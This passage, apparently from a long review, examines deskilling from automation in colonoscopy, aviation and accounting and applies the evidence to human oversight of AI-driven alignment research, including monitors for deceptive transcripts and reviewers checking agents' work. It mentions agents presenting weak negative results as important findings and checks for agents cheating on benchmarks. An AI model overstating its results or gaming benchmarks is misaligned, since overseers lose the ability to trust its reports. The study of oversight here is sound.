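These results make a large lasting loss less likely but don't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of two or three. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced group, which did only 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a five-point change.

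The trial also can't show whether AI slowed the less experienced doctors' learning. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first. They might have improved over that time if they had never used AI, but the trial had no comparison group to test this. Their flat result is therefore evidence against deskilling, but little evidence either way on never-skilling.

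Sánchez's review is incomplete on this question because his search found only the Polish study, which he treats as an early signal, and missed the two studies that found no decline.

### Why the results may differ

The Polish and Norwegian results may disagree less than they seem to. Budzyń and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp fell by about 7%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance (a rough calculation from the published intervals gives p ≈ 0.07).

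Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Polish study's authors, think the timing of the tests matters. The Polish endoscopists switched between days with and without AI. The Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the last phase, so a temporary effect could have worn off. This is plausible, but the Japanese endoscopists also worked without AI during a period when their centre was using it, and their performance did not decline, though three years of practice may have hidden a small loss.

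The choice of outcome could matter too. If doctors mainly miss tiny adenomas after using AI, the Polish detection rate would fall, but a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would barely change. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. But the explanation can't account for the Japanese result, because that study also counted small adenomas.

Or the Norwegian experts may never have relied on the software enough to be affected by it. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Zhou reports a similar lack of benefit at her hospital, where endoscopists in a three-month trial found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without. But Budzyń's endoscopists did not clearly benefit from AI either, and their unaided rate still fell, so a lack of benefit does not rule out a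 later decline.

### Lost skill or reduced effort

An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas may have become worse at recognising them, or she may recognise them as well as ever but look less carefully because she is used to software that warns her.

If AI did cause the Polish decline, reduced effort is a more likely reason than lost skill. The endoscopists had decades of experience and had used AI for little more than three months. They also did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period without it, so they were still practising unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without AI.

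The detection rate also partly measures care. The doctors who criticised the Japanese study think the rate predicts later cancer probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists had higher detection rates than the experts in every phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the less experienced group may have looked more carefully, although this group may also have overestimated the size of polyps. Where the researchers had usable times, the less experienced group took a median of ten minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with nine for the experts.

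An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022) offers a possible mechanism. According to Zhou, viewers watched colonoscopy video sequences, and their eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when AI was marking polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov add that viewers with AI more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. They take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically themselves.

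That would be complacency while the AI is running, like that of the mammogram readers who looked less at cancers the AI had not flagged. It could explain the Polish result only if the narrower search became a habit that persisted when there were no AI markings to wait for. As Zhou notes, Troya and colleagues did not study how exposure to AI affects later performance.

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention. An endoscopist who trusts AI to spot polyps might spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could be a sensible way to work with AI, as long as she returns to scanning carefully when the AI is off. The suggestion is speculative because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well the doctors exposed the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found also did not rise.

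Researchers could separate skill from effort by testing endoscopists on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, before and after several months of AI use, and rewarding them for finding as many as possible. Endoscopists who did as well as before on the recordings but worse in the clinic would still have the skill but be using it less. Withdrawal times and eye movements on AI-free days would provide further evidence. The Norwegian averages don't help much here because they cover a whole phase and could hide a brief dip just after the AI was removed.

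### From finding polyps to judging research

Some alignment work resembles AI-assisted colonoscopy. A researcher may read hundreds of model transcripts for signs of deception while an automated monitor flags suspicious passages. She could get used to skimming whatever the monitor doesn't flag, then keep skimming when she has to read without it. By planting examples of deception in the transcripts, her team could measure this effect more directly than a hospital can.

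The Polish result is a reason for such a team to test its most senior people too, and to start within months of introducing a new tool. It also suggests that comparing work with and without AI may overstate how much AI helps, because regular users may work less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the results of some colonoscopy trials. Zhou thinks the claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

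The colonoscopy studies are much less informative about whether a researcher can judge an argument. Endoscopists repeat the same search many times, and a pathologist can confirm whether what they found was an adenoma. Even then, a study would need about 800 colonoscopies before AI assistance and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. An alignment team will never make that many overall safety assessments, and it has no laboratory test to confirm which ones were right.

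Researchers can also delegate more of their work to AI than endoscopists can. An endoscopist with AI still handles the camera, looks at the whole bowel and decides what to remove, whereas a researcher can hand over an entire experiment. Researchers could therefore lose more skill than the endoscopists in these studies, even if the endoscopists lost none.

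## Pilots and accountants: accident reports, skill tests and a withdrawn system

Airline pilots delegate more of their work than endoscopists do. On an ordinary flight, the autopilot moves the controls, an automatic throttle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows the route. The pilots supervise these systems and take over when something goes wrong. Airlines test pilots regularly in simulators, so researchers can measure what pilots can still do without automation.

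### Which flying skills fade

A 1971 experiment supports Bainbridge's premise that unused skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

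Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas today's airline pilots fly all the time with automation. Casner and colleagues tested whether this is enough to maintain the skills. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre for about five hours. During the sessions, they switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out orders but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

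The pilots had retained their hand-flying skills fairly well. During arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, and on 7 of 48 without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both systems switched off.

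Pilots had more trouble navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, and they lost track of where they were and what came next. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

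Casner and colleagues also made three instruments give false readings and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots:

| False reading (16 pilots) | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Left the assigned path or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

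Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many did not act on it in time. Of the 11 pilots who checked another altimeter, seven still strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, no instrument in the cockpit showed the right speed, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) A research reviewer could likewise feel uneasy about an agent's result but never open the raw data.

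Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, which weakens the results as evidence of deskilling. The exercise was also harder than normal flying, because most of the pilots had never been to the simulated airport and their copilot gave no advice. The contrast between hand-flying and navigation may partly reflect practice, since 11 of the 16 pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none practised navigating by beacons alone. Still, the results match those of the 1971 experiment, in which the pilots had practised neither skill.

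Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their thinking skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, they asked 16 pilots whether their thoughts were on the flight. The pilots' minds had wandered 20% of the time under full automation and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), but with so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation could also arise because inattentive people make more errors, whether or not following the automation closely preserves skill.

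If the pattern carries over to research, a researcher who returns to hands-on work after a year of delegating might quickly get back to writing code but find it harder to keep track of what a series of experiments has shown. An alignment team that tested only coding could then miss the more important loss.

### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after their annual licence check. Each pilot flew a simulator approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then forced the pilot to abandon the landing. The examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good and the other 22% as tolerable but not an example for others to follow, although none had failed the licence check.

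A pilot's total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the past month kept a steadier speed (r = −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). The number of recent approaches accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation. Pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft moved the controls differently but did not keep the aircraft closer to its path.

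Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures and reported 12 significant links, so some are probably due to chance. His p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only results in the expected direction. On two-sided tests, about five of the 12 would remain significant, including the one with speed. Pilots also have some choice over how often they hand-fly, and better pilots may do it more because they find it easy.

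*Flying the Needles*, a later comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots, supports the same conclusion. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less accurately by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

This differs from the mammography experiment, where the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice. Experience may protect judgment for longer than it protects manual flying skill. Or the radiologists may have done better because they were still reading scans every day. An alignment team therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer with fifteen years in the field is still in practice, especially if she has delegated her experiments for the last two.

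Pilots seem to worry about losing their manual skills. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened theirs. This conflicts with the fear that people won't notice their skills fading, although a pilot can feel generally rusty without knowing which errors she would now make.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand.

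The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first failure, killing everyone on board, although no speed display had been wrong for much more than a minute.

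The BEA found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had learned about stalls in basic training and in one or two later simulator sessions, all at low altitude and with the warning expected. Because they had never acquired these high-altitude skills, the gap is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

The cockpit also made the problem hard to diagnose. The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not alert the crew to this. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and it sometimes indicated nose-up when the pilot needed to lower the nose. By design, the stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalled.

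The BEA examined reports from 17 similar incidents and found that those crews also had difficulty analysing the situation, rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and often doubted the stall warning. In the simulator, 15 of Casner's 16 pilots followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning went off. So the Air France crew's first reactions were probably not unusual, and poor design and training may explain them better than a personal loss of skill.

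### Asiana 214

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the Korean airline Asiana crashed while landing in San Francisco. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* records that the signal normally used to guide aircraft down to the runway was out of service for the summer. The crew therefore had to judge the approach by eye. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reports that the pilot flying was new to the 777 and told investigators he had found the prospect of such an approach stressful.

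The aircraft was too high at first. The pilots corrected this but accidentally stopped the automatic throttle from controlling their speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). The aircraft then became too slow and too low. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that by the time the crew realised they should abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall just short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

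The NTSB named four probable causes: the crew managed the descent badly, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off the speed control, nobody monitored the speed adequately, and the crew abandoned the landing too late. It added that the automatic systems were complex and that Boeing's documentation described them inadequately. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

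A pilot who dreads a visual landing may be out of practice or sensibly nervous in an unfamiliar aircraft. Failing to watch the speed could reflect lost skill or be an error of omission, like those that students with intact skills made in Skitka's simulated flight. If the crew believed that the throttle was holding their speed, a clearer display might have saved them regardless of their skill.

Investigators can't rerun the flight with a better-practised crew or a better-designed cockpit to see which would have prevented the crash. To judge that, they would at least need to know how well the same pilots had once flown by hand, and how other crews would have handled the same approach. For Air France 447, the 17 similar incidents offer some of that comparison, and they suggest problems that many crews shared.

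### What regulators now require

The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require airlines to regularly train pilots to hand-fly near a stall and recover from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted the training to include surprises, because crews usually knew which failures to expect in the simulator. The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the Asiana crash, 15 of them to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

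The FAA had already told airlines in January 2013 to encourage hand-flying when conditions were suitable. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings, and to recover from a full stall. European rules now require training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. Hand-flying practice on ordinary flights is voluntary, but in 2022 the FAA added guidance asking airlines to give pilots opportunities for it.

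It is harder to tell whether these measures work. Regulators applied them to whole industries at once, which left no comparison group, and fatal airline crashes are too rare to reveal a modest improvement. The link between recent practice and steadier flying gives some support to regular hand-flying. But seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

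Airlines would probably learn more by randomly varying how often pilots hand-fly for a year, then testing them on failures they had not rehearsed. Such a trial would be easier to run than the equivalent with alignment researchers, because the simulators and examiners already exist.

### Accountants after their software was withdrawn

Accounting is closer to research than flying is, because it is mostly thinking done at a desk. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm that withdrew its software for fixed-asset accounting after more than a decade. Fixed assets are things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. Accountants must track them and spread their cost over the years of use.

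The software had done much of this automatically. Without it, the accountants found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it confidently themselves, although they had remained responsible for the results throughout. They had to relearn the reasoning behind the figures while still doing their jobs. They did recover, which suggests the damage was disruptive but not permanent.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) examines why nobody had noticed the loss of skill earlier. Reliance on the software had made the accountants and their managers complacent. The accounts staff paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the output less carefully. Each of these changes made them more dependent on the software, which encouraged further complacency. As long as the software worked, managers saw nothing in the accounts to suggest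 a problem.

The case is a useful warning against measuring skill by assisted output, but it covers only one firm and relies largely on people's recollections. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Staff also come and go over more than a decade, so some of the missing knowledge may reflect never-skilling. Forgetting how to do a task is often sensible when software does it reliably. It became a problem here because the accountants were still responsible for the results and later had to do the work without the software.

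Alignment researchers would be in a similar position if they had to approve a safety assessment that agents had assembled. They may also have less chance to discover that their judgment had eroded, because a laboratory would be reluctant to switch its agents off.

### What aviation has that research lacks

Pilots need a licence and must keep passing skill tests to go on flying. Researchers face no regular test of whether they can still find the flaw in an experiment. A doctorate certifies that someone could once do independent research, and peer reviewers judge the finished paper, including anything AI contributed to it.

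Passing a check also doesn't mean a pilot is in good practice, as the 22% in Ebbatson's study show. Tests of researchers would have the same weakness if everyone knew what kind of error to expect. The BEA's call for surprise suggests varying the errors and not announcing when they will appear. This matters for any plan to keep researchers in practice by having them work without AI.

Simulator training is harder to copy in research. An airline can recreate an engine failure and know exactly what the pilot should do. Researchers can be tested in the same way on experiments with planted errors, but not on an overall safety assessment, which has no known correct answer.

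Research may be better equipped than aviation to investigate its mistakes. The BEA needed almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor, and then asked for cockpit cameras because the recorders could not show everything the pilots had seen. A laboratory can save every prompt, transcript and result, along with a record of what each reviewer opened before approving the work. But an investigation can start only after someone notices that a conclusion was wrong, and a mistaken safety assessment may be harder to notice than a crash.

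Crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed before Air France 447 crashed, but the BEA concluded that the industry's reporting systems had not identified the pattern. Alignment teams could also learn from near misses, such as a flawed result that one reviewer approved and another caught by luck, but they would have to record these cases even when no harm followed.

Automation can make flying safer overall even if it erodes pilots' skills, and Hart said in the same statement that it had made aviation safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation cuts the emergencies that pilots must handle by hand from 100 to 20 per million flights, while loss of practice raises the share that end in a crash from 2% to 5%. Crashes would still fall from two per million flights to one.

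AI could bring alignment research the same net benefit, but that would be harder to confirm without an equivalent of aviation's crash counts.

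## Evidence from AI laboratories and working researchers

Anthropic has asked its staff how they work with its Claude models and has published records of how people use its coding tool. Other researchers have timed programmers, surveyed technical workers and given agents real research questions. These studies cover work much closer to alignment research than flying or colonoscopy, but most measure how much people delegate or how they think AI affects them, and few test their judgment. AI laboratories also have no equivalent of the checks pilots must pass to keep their licences.

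### What Anthropic's staff hand over

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They may have taken that phrase to mean anything from no checking to light checking.

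People mostly delegated tasks that were dull, low in stakes or easy to check. They kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. That is roughly the division of labour that alignment plans assume, but many staff called the boundary a moving target. Anthropic's analysis of 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, suggests that it was moving quickly:

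| Claude Code at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts involving design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |

The first row doesn't show that Claude took over the planning, because an engineer can discuss a design with Claude and still make every decision. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Engineers whose trust grows this way could be well calibrated or complacent, and Anthropic would have needed to measure how often Claude was right on each kind of task to tell which.

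Anthropic calls the central worry a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. This is Bainbridge's argument, now made by people in the operator's position. One engineer worried less about losing the skills themselves than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer said Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way" and that it took experience to see the problem.

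The staff disagreed about how much this matters. Some missed what they used to learn by accident when debugging by hand, which made them read code and documentation that turned out to be useful later. One admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if necessary, as the accountants in the fixed-asset case did. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and would worry more if they were earlier in their career.

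Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55% of respondents. It was also where the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind. That is a reason to test debugging first, but not evidence that Anthropic's staff have got worse at it.

The sample probably overrepresents people with strong views about Claude. About half of the respondents answered a post on Anthropic's internal chat, and the rest replied to a direct message, which had a 31% response rate. Their answers were not anonymous, and their employer sells Claude. Above all, Anthropic asked respondents whether their skills were fading but did not test those skills.

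### Eight times as much code

Delegation has grown since that survey. By Anthropic's own count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024, though more code isn't the same as more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

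Kwa says this is a personal view that some colleagues reject, and adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. This is a small example of a researcher relying on AI to check a claim about AI research.

The volume of code matters to reviewers even if much of it is worth little. If they spent as many hours reviewing as before, each line would get an eighth as much time. If they still caught the same share of errors, they would miss eight times as many under the missed-error formula, unless the error rate fell.

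### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Staff surveys depend on people knowing how AI affects their work. METR tested a simple version of this assumption in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to complete a total of 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

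The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The trial's participants had logged their own working times, so their mistake is surprising. But each of them did only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, too few for one person to detect a 19% difference reliably. They seem to have relied on an impression that AI was helping. A researcher who feels that her judgment is as sharp as ever may be relying on a similar impression, and she has no measurement to check it against. However, the trial compared participants' estimates only with their working times, so it doesn't show that people misjudge their own skill.

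The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no change (METR, 2026). METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and thinks the true figure is probably larger, because some programmers avoided the trial or held back tasks when they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held tasks back.

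One programmer in METR's study completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another said working the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made participants less willing to do these tasks. Reluctance to work without AI doesn't show that people have become unable to, but it makes a loss of skill harder to detect, because the people who rely on AI most may be the least willing to take a test without it.

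Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap may exist partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that the project didn't really need.

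METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have adjusted their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may do different work. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general.

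### A safety assessment that relied on a staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

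METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result whether all 16 had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

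Five employees did not initially choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had given the reassuring answer. METR thought this difference could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

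Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of the review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

METR also thought that Anthropic's question about full automation was too narrow. Agents that ran every experiment and analysed every result could greatly and dangerously speed up AI progress even if people still chose the research direction.

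METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

There is no sign that reliance on AI caused these mistakes, since people have long written leading questionnaires. But the case offers a rare look at how people put together part of an overall safety assessment, and it shows that they can make mistakes well before agents produce most of the evidence. It also shows the value of reviewers with relevant experience. METR doubted the survey partly because it had run the trial in which programmers misjudged their speed. The terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

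### Confidence and critical thinking

People may also check less when they trust the AI more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. The workers said whether they had thought critically about each task, for example by checking the AI's output against another source. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

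This could be complacency, or people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues took the type of task into account, but two tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. The study also relied on workers noticing and remembering their own thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's answer without changing a word may have considered it carefully first.

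Confidence in one's own ability is also a poor substitute for skill. In the experiment on secure programming, participants who wrote worse code were more confident in it. A confident reviewer may check more often than an unsure one without finding more errors.

### Who makes the decisions, and what expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses usage records rather than people's memories. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

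In research, execution decisions can determine the result, so a researcher could make every planning decision and still not know why a measured rate of deception fell.

The model also rated how much expertise people showed in the task. It counted a session as a verified success if the person appeared to have achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Anthropic adjusted these figures for differences such as the kind of work and its estimated value.

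The measures overlap, which could exaggerate the benefit of expertise. The model rated people as more expert if they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. A session that went well for other reasons could therefore have made the person look more skilled.

Anthropic found only a modest difference between intermediate users and experts. If that were true of research, a researcher who slipped from expert to intermediate would still get most of the benefit of working with an agent. But a session can count as a verified success if the tests pass and the user approves the result, even if the code contains an error nobody noticed. Experts may be most useful for catching those errors, and Anthropic's measure can't show whether they do.

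Experts also gave Claude more to do at a time. In a typical expert session, each instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a typical novice session. This left experts, who were best able to check Claude's work, with the most to check after each instruction.

### Two papers rejected by people who had done the research

The results of open-ended research can rarely be checked with a set test, so someone has to judge them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000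 of model credits to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault on their own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as important findings. In the tables project, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

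AI reviewers had spotted many of the same problems. The agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent, which never accepted one in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final review of the tables paper made much the same objection as Nguyen. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight. A person relying on these reviews would have had to decide which one to believe and which criticisms were fatal.

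The human reviewers were unusually well placed to do this because they had spent months on the same questions, and Nguyen could name earlier papers that had already covered much of the same material. If agents do most of the research in future, the people who review it may never have answered a similar question themselves.

It is hard to say how much that experience mattered, because Kirgis and colleagues did not ask less experienced people to review the same papers, and both papers were plainly poor. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text. A reviewer with much weaker judgment might also have rejected them. A harder test would use a paper that looks publishable but contains a fatal mistake.

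The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, though a different agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. As agents improve, their papers will probably have fewer obvious faults, and reviewers will need better judgment to find the remaining ones.

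Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators to predict how the agents would do. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. Most also expected the agents to lack creativity and judgment, and they were right about that. So even people who study AI for a living can be wrong about which parts of research an agent does well, and they can't calibrate their trust in it without knowing which parts those are.

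### What people still did in automated alignment research

The agents did much better when they had a benchmark to improve. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues on reducing alignment failures such as deception, people and AI systems divided the work roughly like this:

| Part of the work | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picked ten known failures | None |
| Measuring success | Chose the benchmarks and inspected samples from each | Graded many of the answers; invented and judged the audit scenarios |
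| Keeping the agents honest | Set the rules, such as no training on benchmark data | Approved each method's code; looked for cheating afterwards |
| Finding a method | Supplied ideas for comparison | Surveyed the literature, proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the models |

People set the conditions, while AI systems checked most of the results. The agents produced far too many methods for anyone to check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, so that a person could follow what it had tried and the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards. These papers make human review easier but don't remove the need for it.

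The main check people did by hand was choosing the benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, they looked at about 25 examples and 25 model responses. If ten of a benchmark's 200 examples were faulty, a random sample of 25 would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. The person would then have to recognise the fault, which takes the kind of judgment that reliance on AI might erode.

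Human ideas for methods added little. Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years in the field. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents could try about 150 methods. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

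For problems with good benchmarks, it may therefore matter little if researchers get worse at inventing training methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. They did not test how well people choose benchmarks, or whether people would stay good at it after years of leaving the experiments to agents.

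Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to hybrid bootstrapping, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive, but people had still chosen the ten failures the audit covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, so someone has to notice it first.

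### Narrower topics and missed citations

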